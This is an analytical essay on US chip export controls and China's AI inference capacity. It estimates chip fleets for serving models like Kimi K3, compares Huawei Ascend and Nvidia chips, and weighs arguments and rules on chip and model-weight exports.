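Huawei and the hosting company SiliconFlow wrote the paper and ran the Ascend tests, but took the Nvidia figures from other teams' reports. For the decode test, they also assumed that the model accepts 70% of the draft layers' guesses, the same rate assumed in the SGLang test. In an earlier test, DeepSeek found that the two-die Ascend 910C had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. Better software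 and faster connections could explain the improvement, but 60% to 90% is the safer range.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise throughput per unit of arithmetic speed, where the Ascend beats both Nvidia chips, with 1.29 decode tokens per second per trillion FLOP/s against 1.10 for the H100. This ratio is a poor guide to how good a chip is, because a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory always scores well on it in decode. The H20, for example, scores 2.3.

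The GB200 is the fairer comparison because both systems link many chips. With 2,000-token prompts, the Ascend decoded 2,360 tokens per second per chip, compared with 7,583 and 13,386 in LMSYS's two GB200 tests. A whole CloudMatrix with every chip decoding would match between one and two GB200 racks, but it has more than five times as many chips as one rack.

There is evidence that Ascend chips can run DeepSeek V4, but much less about how fast. Huawei said its Ascend 950 chips supported V4 on the day of release. Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reports DeepSeek's warning that throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped large linked systems of the 950PR in volume, which DeepSeek expected in the second half of 2026. By June, TrendForce (2026) reported that V4 was running on the 950 platform and that Huawei planned to offer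 the 950DT on its cloud in August, ahead of schedule. Older Ascend chips can run the smaller model, V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a product guide from the software company Alauda, describes running it on 16 Ascend 910B3s, which handled up to 32 long conversations at once without errors.

Spheron, a GPU rental company, lists the 950DT at 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s, which makes its TPP about 8,000, half the H100's. Judging roughly from these specifications, the 950DT could decode about as well as an H100 for small batches because it reads memory faster. The 950PR, at 1.4 TB/s, would be much slower at decode. McGuire treats the 950's lower TPP compared with the 910C as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips. That may be right about manufacturing, but a lower TPP doesn't rule out fast decode.

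### A fleet for one million developers

These measurements let us estimate how many chips a large group of users needs. Suppose one million software developers each generate one million output tokens a day with Kimi K2.6. That is a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second.

At the per-rack averages calculated earlier (125,000 output tokens per second for 25k:1k requests and 10,400 for 128k:1k), the developers would need about 93 racks (6,700 GPUs) for the shorter prompts and about 1,100 racks (80,000 GPUs) for the longer ones. Both cases produce the same number of output tokens, so the twelvefold difference is due entirely to prompt length.

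Both figures assume the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If the developers did all of it in an eight-hour day, the fleet would need to be three times as large, or 20,000 and 240,000 GPUs. Caching 90% of each long prompt would cut the 80,000 GPUs to about 18,000, based on the 4.5-fold gain given by the simple rule.

The long-prompt estimate may be optimistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports up to 226 tokens per second per GPU for R1 with 128,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. If those are output tokens, each request took about 35 GPU-seconds. With a 1,000-token answer, a request would take between 4 and 35 GPU-seconds, depending on how much of the original time was prefill. The K2.6 estimate implies about 7 GPU-seconds, near the low end of that range. Part of the difference is that R1 has twice as many attention heads as K2.6 and therefore needs more prefill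 arithmetic.

We can estimate how many other chips would do the GB200's work by comparing stage tests on DeepSeek's models. LMSYS's two decode results for the GB200 are about 3 to 6 times what vLLM's developers measured on the H200 and Huawei measured on the Ascend, and 11 to 20 times Ant Group's result for the H20.

| Chip | Chips that replace one GB200 | Fleet at 25k:1k | Fleet at 128k:1k, no caching |
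|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 or GB300 | 1 | 6,700 | 80,000 |
| H200 or Ascend 910C | 3 to 6 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 240,000 to 480,000 |
| H20 | 11 to 20 | 75,000 to 130,000 | 0.9 to 1.6 million |

All the figures in the table are calculated, and the ratios come from tests with prompts of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Longer prompts need more arithmetic, so the last column probably underestimates the number of H20s needed. The ratios also assume that Chinese operators tune their software as well as the teams that ran the tests did.

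### How many chips China has

Estimates of China's chip supply differ by a factor of two even for a single year. McGuire collects estimates for Huawei and adds scenarios for later years, and Somala cites an estimate for the H20.

| Chips | Who made the estimate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chips, 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
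| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | McGuire's scenarios | 1 million to 2 million |
| Huawei AI chips, 2027 | McGuire's scenarios | 2 million to 4 million |
| H20s made in 2024 | SemiAnalysis | more than 1 million, most of them probably for China |

McGuire's higher scenarios are deliberately generous to Huawei, to test whether it could catch up with Nvidia even then. His generous case for 2025 is 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate.

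The 2025 estimates also count different things. Somala reports that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B that year. That is 400,000 chips, the top of the range, but the 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so the plan is equivalent to about 250,000 of the 910C.

Huawei's chip output may be limited more by its supply of high-bandwidth memory than by its supply of dies. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. McGuire says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs if Huawei had enough memory.

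Assuming Huawei made 200,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025, serving the million developers would take 5% to 20% of that output at 25k:1k. At 128k:1k without caching, it would take from 60% to more than 200%.

China's total stock is harder to estimate than its yearly supply because it includes A100s, A800s and H800s that companies stockpiled before the rules tightened, and Somala gives no number for those. If we count only the H20s from 2024 and Huawei's 2025 output, the stock is equivalent to roughly 80,000 to 220,000 GB200s at the ratios above. The developers' long-prompt fleet would use between a third and nearly all of that. Training and every other AI service would have to share the same chips.

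Purchases could change this total quickly. The roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report described earlier, would add the equivalent of 100,000 to 200,000 GB200s, about as much as the other two sources combined.

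## Whether chip export controls work, judged by these measurements

Analysts can use open weights to estimate how many chips a service of a given size needs, so these estimates are better evidence of whether the controls limit China's ability to run AI than of whether they slow its AI development. Analysts studying the same models make four different arguments about the controls. More than one of them can be right, since controls that let some chips through may still limit how many users a company can serve.

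### The argument that scarcity produces efficient models

On January 29, 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American engineers can usually add more chips, so they feel little pressure to use each one efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't, so they looked for cheaper ways to train. Once China makes its own leading chips, the article argued, it will have the efficient methods as well. It advised the United States to invest at home and spend less effort holding back its rivals.

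The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument over whether chip export controls work. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind as saying that the controls and the American data-centre boom both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She cites Mooncake, a system that Moonshot built because it didn't have enough GPUs, as an example of useful scarcity.

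K3's files support part of this. The model has three times as many active parameters as K2.6, yet a 100,000-token conversation takes about half as much cache. But a low cost per token doesn't mean that few chips are needed. SemiAnalysis's cost of $0.08 per million tokens for K3 on a GB300 rack implies about 8,000 tokens per second per chip. A median coding session in its tests has 65 turns of about 143,000 tokens each, or 9.3 million tokens. By those figures, the session costs $0.74 and takes 19 minutes of one chip's time. A million developers who each ran ten such sessions a day would keep about 134,000 GB300s busy around the clock.

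Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models, as Moonshot did with K3. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted that American companies would do the same after DeepSeek R1, adopting the new techniques while keeping their compute budgets. In a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk written just after R1's release, Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets small companies reach a given ability at lower cost, from a "performance effect", which lets companies with large clusters build stronger models with the same methods.

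This weakens Somala's calculation that China could run twice as much inference as the United States if it had 15 times less hardware but were 30 times more efficient. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. That figure looks like a ratio of prices, which include OpenAI's margin, since Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's API price at about 4% of o1's, a 25-fold difference. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so American hosts could run it on better chips, which removes any efficiency advantage China gets from the model itself.

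Heim and Huang add that efficient methods take many chips to discover. DeepSeek ran a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly another of 50,000 H800s, and it probably needed them for trial and error. It also bought the H800s legally, so V3 tested the first version of the rules, which BIS tightened in October 2023. Somala expects such rules to take one to two years to have much effect. K3 appeared nearly three years after the change, so the delay is mostly no longer an excuse for the rules, unless Moonshot trained K3 on chips that they forbid.

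Efficient Chinese models are good evidence that the controls didn't stop a small company from building a strong model, but they give little reason to think China can do without large numbers of chips.

### The argument that the controls bind on serving

On July 19, 2026, three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions. The company wrote on X that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limits of its capacity. The Korea Times reported that existing subscribers kept their access and that Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users noticed that K3 ran more slowly than its American rivals. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that new subscribers were still on a waiting list when Moonshot released the weights about a week later.

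Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, had predicted this kind of trouble the day before. Fedasiuk wrote that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would probably cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy, and that Chinese companies still struggle to make such chips at scale. Denying them high-end hardware therefore "degrades their ability to directly serve AI to global publics". In another passage, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, Fedasiuk says the race to train the best model has reached "a sort of equilibrium" because Chinese labs reproduce American advances within months. The ability to serve models then matters most, and it depends on high-bandwidth memory, chip packaging, data-centre construction and electricity.

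Heim and Huang similarly argued in early 2025 that chip controls can hardly stop a single training run but can slow an AI ecosystem, because AI companies use 60% to 80% of their compute for deployment. Some of that deployment also helps development, since deployed models generate training data for later ones.

If K3's pre-training took 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as estimated earlier, and the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their 16-bit speed, the run took between 3 and 15 million GB300-hours. The million developers with ten coding sessions a day would use about 3.2 million GB300-hours daily, matching the pre-training run in one to five days. If experiments and other research took four to ten times as much compute as that run, as Denain and Wu's spending shares suggest, the developers would match all of it in between four days and seven weeks. Ten sessions a day is heavy use, but even at one session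 a day they would pass the pre-training run within seven weeks.

The main objection is that launch surges strain capacity at every AI company. Heim and Huang, who favour controls, concede that usage spikes had disrupted service at companies with more compute than DeepSeek. A company with only enough chips for ordinary demand will run short in launch week wherever it is based. The pause by itself is therefore weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

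Moonshot's response to the shortage is more informative. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on four unnamed sources, that the company tried to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in European data centres. One source described clusters of 8,000 or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to serve users, while a third knew of interest in training clusters as well. None said a deal had closed.

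Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. For a deal in Indonesia, it reportedly agreed to pay about half the contract in advance, when 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A company that accepts such terms lacks chips more than money. CNBC attributes the premium partly to operators' fear that Washington would ban these deals. Whether the premium mostly reflects that risk or the chip shortage, it is a cost of the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

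### The argument that the controls measure the wrong thing

Somala wrote *Ban the H20* while Nvidia could still sell that chip to China freely. He argues that the US designed its limits around training, which needs arithmetic speed, even though progress increasingly depends on inference, which often needs memory. The answers that reasoning models write become training data for better models. He also argues that automated AI researchers would let a country with more inference capacity test more ideas at once.

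To support the point about memory, he notes that GPUs use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when they generate tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training. He also notes that the arithmetic speed of GPUs has grown about threefold every two years, while memory capacity and bandwidth have grown only about 1.6-fold. A rule that ranks chips by arithmetic speed alone will therefore overstate how far an older or deliberately slowed chip lags at inference.

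The sales figures also support him. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* says that the H800 and H20, which Nvidia sold legally, made up the vast majority of the chips China obtained. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that by the end of 2025 China would have 790,000 A800s and H800s and 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, together well over half of its total.

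The measurements only partly support the complaint about the unit. The table shows how many chips of each type a buyer could have under a hypothetical cap of 12 million TPP, the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. The last column converts those counts into GB200s using the ratios from the earlier decode tests. All the figures are calculated.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Decode capacity, in GB200s |
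|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 300 |
| H200 | 16,000 | 750 | 125 to 250 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | about 5,000 | 250 to 460 |

Per unit of TPP, the H20 decodes between one and four times as much as the H200, and at most about 1.5 times as much as the GB200. So TPP is a fair measure of total capacity for a busy service with short prompts. The larger mistake was limiting each chip's performance but not the number of chips. Although each H20 is weak, Somala's figure of a million H20s in 2024 is equivalent to about 50,000 to 90,000 GB200s.

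Memory matters more, and Somala's case gets stronger, when each chip serves few users or when conversations are long and their prompts are mostly cached. He concedes that DeepSeek's compressed cache makes arithmetic matter more again for short and medium contexts, and arithmetic is where the newest chips do best.

China's many small, disconnected GPU clusters, left over from a rush to build models in 2023, can still run smaller models but have lost value for the largest ones. Somala argued that these clusters suited inference well, which was reasonable when a good model fitted on one server. K3, however, needs several linked servers of H20s.

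The US has since gone against Somala's advice by letting H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue and by approving sales of the much stronger H200. China's internet regulator did more to keep H20s out by banning Chinese companies from buying them, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts.

### The argument that the controls leak

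Companies can rent chips instead of owning them. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. After K3's release he repeated that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad, which makes part of the controls pointless.

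The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the data-centre capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie said the contracts were legal and would have been legal even for data centres inside the United States.

BIS had encouraged that view. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by early November. BIS then issued its own rule, claiming that the 2023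 wording had always prohibited such rentals. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand the agency's authority, which gives data-centre operators an opening to challenge it.

The rule also applies to chips already in data centres abroad. If an operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese entities. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

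The rule had an effect within days. The Jakarta Post relays a report in The Information that Moonshot had walked away from its $150 million Indonesian contract for Nvidia's B300 chips. At an ownership cost of about $2.31 per chip-hour, $150 million would buy at most 65 million chip-hours. By the estimates above, that is enough for four to twenty pre-training runs of K3's size, but only about 20 days of service to the million heavy users. Losing such a contract therefore reduces a company's ability to serve users more than its ability to train one model.

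Operators could still stay under the threshold by splitting the work among sites. BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads. The threshold allows about 200 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each, or nearly three racks, and one rack is enough to run K3. Unlike a training run, which has to link its chips, a chat service can send different users to separate data centres that never exchange data. The rule's effect on inference will depend heavily on whether BIS interprets those centres as sharing a workload.

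Chips that Chinese companies buy under licence are hard to monitor too. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has almost no leverage to enforce a buyer's security plan once the chips have left the United States.

Leaks weaken the controls but don't make them useless, because a rental with half the price due up front is worse for the customer than an ordinary purchase. The same facts also support opposite policies. Brookings cited the black market and foreign data centres as reasons to rethink the controls, while BIS cites circumvention through foreign data centres as the reason to extend them.

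### The claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post and reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 while switching access methods to avoid detection. The post as quoted gives no evidence for its claims, and Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

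In a separate account summarised by Tom's Hardware, unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot used two Chinese companies that had Blackwell chips in their own data centres. They said neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers across data centres. The same report says that Moonshot relies on H20s for inference.

The two accounts agree that the chips were Blackwell but differ on where they were and who held them, and the legal consequences differ too. US rules barred any sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but renting them in Thailand seemed to be allowed in July, when Tom's Hardware wrote its article. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that BIS is investigating whether Chinese companies obtained restricted chips, and that Treasury Secretary Scott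 Bessent has said Chinese companies that illegally copy American AI could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

The published weights can't settle the matter, but they can be used to estimate how many chips K3's pre-training would have taken. The table gives the calculated number needed to finish it in 100 days, again assuming the chips run at 15% to 35% of their 16-bit speed.

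| Chip | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| GB300 | 1,300 to 6,200 |
| H800 | 3,300 to 15,600 |
| H20 | 22,000 to 104,000 |

Training K3 on H20s alone would have taken a very large cluster, so Moonshot plausibly used stronger chips. Those could have been H800s, which Chinese companies bought legally in 2023. K3's 4-bit number format is weak evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, which have circuits for the format that Nvidia's previous generation lacks. But Moonshot could equally have chosen the format for customers with Blackwell chips.

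If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence that scarcity makes Chinese companies inventive. It would also support the view that a few thousand diverted or rented chips are enough to build a strong model, which is roughly what Heim and Huang said controls could not easily prevent.

### What changes when the weights are public

While Moonshot was the only host of K3, its shortage of chips limited everyone's use of the model. After the weights were released, many other companies began serving it, some of them on Blackwell racks that Moonshot can't buy. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology policy, as saying "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

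From then on, a shortage in China limits Chinese services more than it limits use of the model. A customer in Germany who finds Moonshot's service full can get the same model from an American host at nearly the same price. Moonshot loses the revenue and the usage data that would help it train K3's successor, but the model's reputation keeps growing, along with any influence that brings.

Whether the controls work depends on their aim. The chip shortage still limits how much Chinese companies can earn and learn from users after they publish a model's weights. But chip controls on China can do very little to keep the world from adopting Chinese models, because the chips that serve those models are outside China. The November rule doesn't seem to change this, since a host outside China that runs K3 for its own non-Chinese customers gives no Chinese company access to its computers.

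The controls may have encouraged Chinese labs to release open weights. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, guesses that three-quarters of the Chinese government's tolerance for open releases comes from blindness to AI's risks. He attributes the rest to a lack of chips for serving customers, which would make open weights partly an unintended result of US policy. The Decoder notes that OpenAI competes with these models. Chan thinks limited compute makes the strategy more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

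Publication also benefits American chip makers. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) pointed out that running K3 at full quality takes an expensive cluster of Nvidia GPUs, so excitement about the model was good news for Nvidia, even though investors had just sold its stock.

A government that wants to limit adoption has to restrict the hosts instead. According to The Week's *AI*, US officials considered an order in 2025 that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. K3 revived the idea. About 200 smaller technology companies objected in a letter that restrictions wouldn't stop the models from spreading but would weaken American start-ups that use them. China could also end the arrangement itself, as Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*.

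Heim and Huang distinguish uses that require running a model at enormous scale, such as mass surveillance, from those that need only one user. A chip shortage inside China is a real barrier to the first kind, but it does almost nothing to stop a single team from running K3 on a few rented servers.

### What the measurements cannot show

We can't tell from an operator's files and benchmark runs who owns the chips or where they are. K3 gives the same answers whether it runs in Jakarta or Beijing. We can calculate how many chips a given volume of tokens requires, but Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens it serves. Even if it did, we couldn't tell whether the chips were owned or rented.

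National chip totals don't settle whether export controls work. CSIS estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips and China had 4.6 million at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which are hard to count, and chips that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds, though these are the two channels in dispute. It also includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, while the estimates McGuire collected for 2025 alone range from 200,000 to 400,000. Harithas argues that totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one leading company, and he expects Beijing to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. If it does, outsiders might not learn of a major advance until a year or two later.

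Nobody can observe what China would have done without export controls. DeepSeek and Moonshot might have developed the same efficient designs with plenty of chips, since every company that pays for inference gains from cheaper tokens. Or they might have trained much larger models and kept them private. The Brookings argument relies on one guess about this and its critics rely on the opposite one, and parameter counts can't show which is right. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same company before and after a rule change.

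### Whether closed developers should disclose the same figures

Judging a compute gap requires figures from both sides, but most American frontier models are closed. The earlier estimates of GPT-5.5's active parameters run from about 100 to 420 billion. In a LessWrong discussion, *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, one commenter guessed 650 billion for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Claude Mythos 5, choosing figures consistent with an 80% profit margin for Anthropic. The same commenter put K3 at about 65 billion, or 71 billion with two extra experts. Moonshot's model card later gave 104 billion for K3, but nobody can check the Claude guesses in that way.

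Comparable disclosure would include total and active parameters, the attention design, typical request lengths, and output tokens per chip-hour on a named chip. Policymakers could then see whether an American company needs more or fewer chips than a Chinese one to complete the same task. Claims that China is winning on efficiency currently rest on comparing measurements of Chinese models with guesses about American ones. Disclosure would also improve forecasts of American companies' chip and power needs, which matter for a rule requiring exporters to certify that sales to China don't delay American orders. IAPS thinks BIS will find these certifications very hard to check.

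The main argument against disclosure is that published methods help rivals. Moonshot built K2.6 and K3 with the compressed attention that DeepSeek had published, and the SGLang team came close to DeepSeek's serving speed about two months after DeepSeek described its system. Rhodium Group expected companies outside China to copy DeepSeek's techniques too. Somala calls the open release of an American model a form of technology transfer if the model is more advanced than what China already has. A full account of how OpenAI or Anthropic serves its models would presumably greatly help a Chinese company with too few chips, because better software can substitute for extra hardware.

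This objection applies much more strongly to disclosing methods than to disclosing totals. A figure such as tokens per chip-hour shows that a certain speed is possible, but not the routing, caching and low-level code that achieve it, though it still gives competitors a target. An active-parameter count would also expose profit margins, since anyone could work out the cost of a token and compare it with the price.

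Claims about closed models are also harder to verify. Outsiders can check a claim about an open model by loading its weights, but for a closed model they would have to trust the developer or send an auditor. A developer that wants looser rules on its own chip purchases, or tighter ones on China's, has a reason to distort the numbers. Confidential reports to a government agency with the right to test the model would keep the numbers from rivals and reduce concern about honesty, but the public, including most of the analysts cited here, would learn nothing from them.

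### Observations that would favour each argument

- Scarcity produces efficient models. The evidence to look for is a Chinese developer that serves a model as good as the best American ones, to a comparable number of users, on chips that it could legally buy. A strong model by itself has already proved compatible with a severe shortage. Designs that Chinese developers invent and well-supplied American ones see no reason to copy would also suggest that scarcity matters.
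- The controls bind on serving. Waiting lists at Chinese companies should then last for months after a launch, when those at American companies have cleared. On OpenRouter, third-party hosts should take a growing share of the tokens for each Chinese model while the developer's own share shrinks. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong and Chinese services quickly became faster, that would be strong support.
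- The controls measure the wrong thing. Chinese operators would pay more per unit of TPP for chips with fast memory, and would run agents on them at costs close to those of chips that the rules forbid. If they leave H20s idle and compete for chips with more arithmetic, TPP is a better measure than Somala thinks.
- The controls leak. The clearest test falls around February 17, 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies must have a licence. If Moonshot and others then raise prices, ration access or cancel more contracts, they had been relying on rented chips and the rule has cut them off. If nothing changes, either rentals were never important or the companies have found another route, and customs seizures or the BIS investigation would have to show which.

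## Export rules that depend on a model's size or training compute

Some export rules restrict AI models as well as chips, and use a model's size or training compute to decide which models need a licence. The United States adopted such a rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026. Under these rules, an error in measuring a model can change whether its developer may send it abroad.

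### The US line at 10^26 FLOP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set worldwide limits on chips and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations in training. BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. According to The National Law Review, applicants outside a short list of allied countries faced a presumption of denial.

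BIS focused on weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and rivals can reverse engineer what isn't published. Weights take a large training run to produce, but a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in moments. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an API. A company in Brazil could therefore query a closed American model, but the developer would generally have needed authorisation to store the weights there.

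When BIS issued the rule, Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, told ChinaTalk that a training run of this size would cost more than $100 million in compute. DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with his estimate. The threshold is about 30 times V3's estimated training compute, or roughly 85 million H800-hours, which would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour.

Open weights never needed a licence under the rule, whatever their training compute. As the National Law Review explains, the rule also did not control closed models that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models trained with less could then have been exported without a licence. BIS would have gained little by restricting them when anyone could download a model trained with at least as much compute.

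A separate test applied to closed models built by training an open model further. The control covered them only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and 25% of the compute used for the most advanced open model. If K3, at an estimated 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, were the most advanced open model, neither threshold would have changed.

The moving threshold was hard to apply because training compute can't be read from a model's weights. The developer of a closed model would have known its own training compute but would have had to compare it with that of someone else's open model. If outsiders had estimated the leading open model's training compute at 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a company with a closed model at 1.5 × 10^26 couldn't have known whether it needed a licence. It could have classified the model itself, relied on technical opinions from two government bodies, or asked BIS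 to decide.

No company had to resolve such a case, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS also removed the classification for model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a provision covering weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

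The US government has since restricted models without using a threshold. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreign person could use two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review reports that Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. Naming a model requires no estimate of its size, and a developer can't avoid the restriction by changing the design. But other developers can't tell in advance whether the government will restrict their next model.

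### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies (Announcement 48). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them. The ministries would ban exports of some and require a licence for others.

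For large models, the licence would cover "core technology". According to ChinaTalk (2026), that means the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training and speeding up inference. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
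- the model has reached a "global leading level", which means a top-ten place in the world on public evaluations.

The first number also appears in the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2023 US executive order and a California law. The Commerce Ministry said it had looked at international practice.

The draft also contains tests based on training data. China's data laws label the most sensitive information "core data" and a broader class "important data". The ministries would ban the export of models trained on core data. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model trained on important data would need a licence unless the data is legally public, or makes up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used and meets several safety conditions. Nobody outside the developer could check that share, which for a model trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2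 would be about 15 billion tokens, or something like 100,000 books.

The proposed treatment of a model that meets one of the three tests also depends on how the model reaches foreign customers, as the table shows.

| Route to the foreign customer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The customer uses an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
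| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The customer downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer privately licenses the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for APIs comes from a Commerce Ministry statement described in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A ministry spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that licences for open-source technology would be cleared immediately on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the newspaper it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

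The Chinese draft exempts only open weights that are already public, whereas the American exemption from BIS covered all open weights. Publishing a new large model would still count as an export under the draft, even if the licence were granted automatically.

Since October 16, the announcement has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry beforehand, including exports they had begun but not finished. This requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use, and transferring control of its owner to a foreign company. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence for model weights as an example. The registration form also has questions about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be aimed at open releases. Akin wrote on November 20 that the range of activities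 companies must register was still unsettled.

Comments on the draft closed on November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on December 3, so the thresholds may change.

### Kimi K3 under each test

Kimi K3 was the first large test case for these criteria, though it came out three months before the Chinese draft.

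| Test | What is known about K3 | Does K3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
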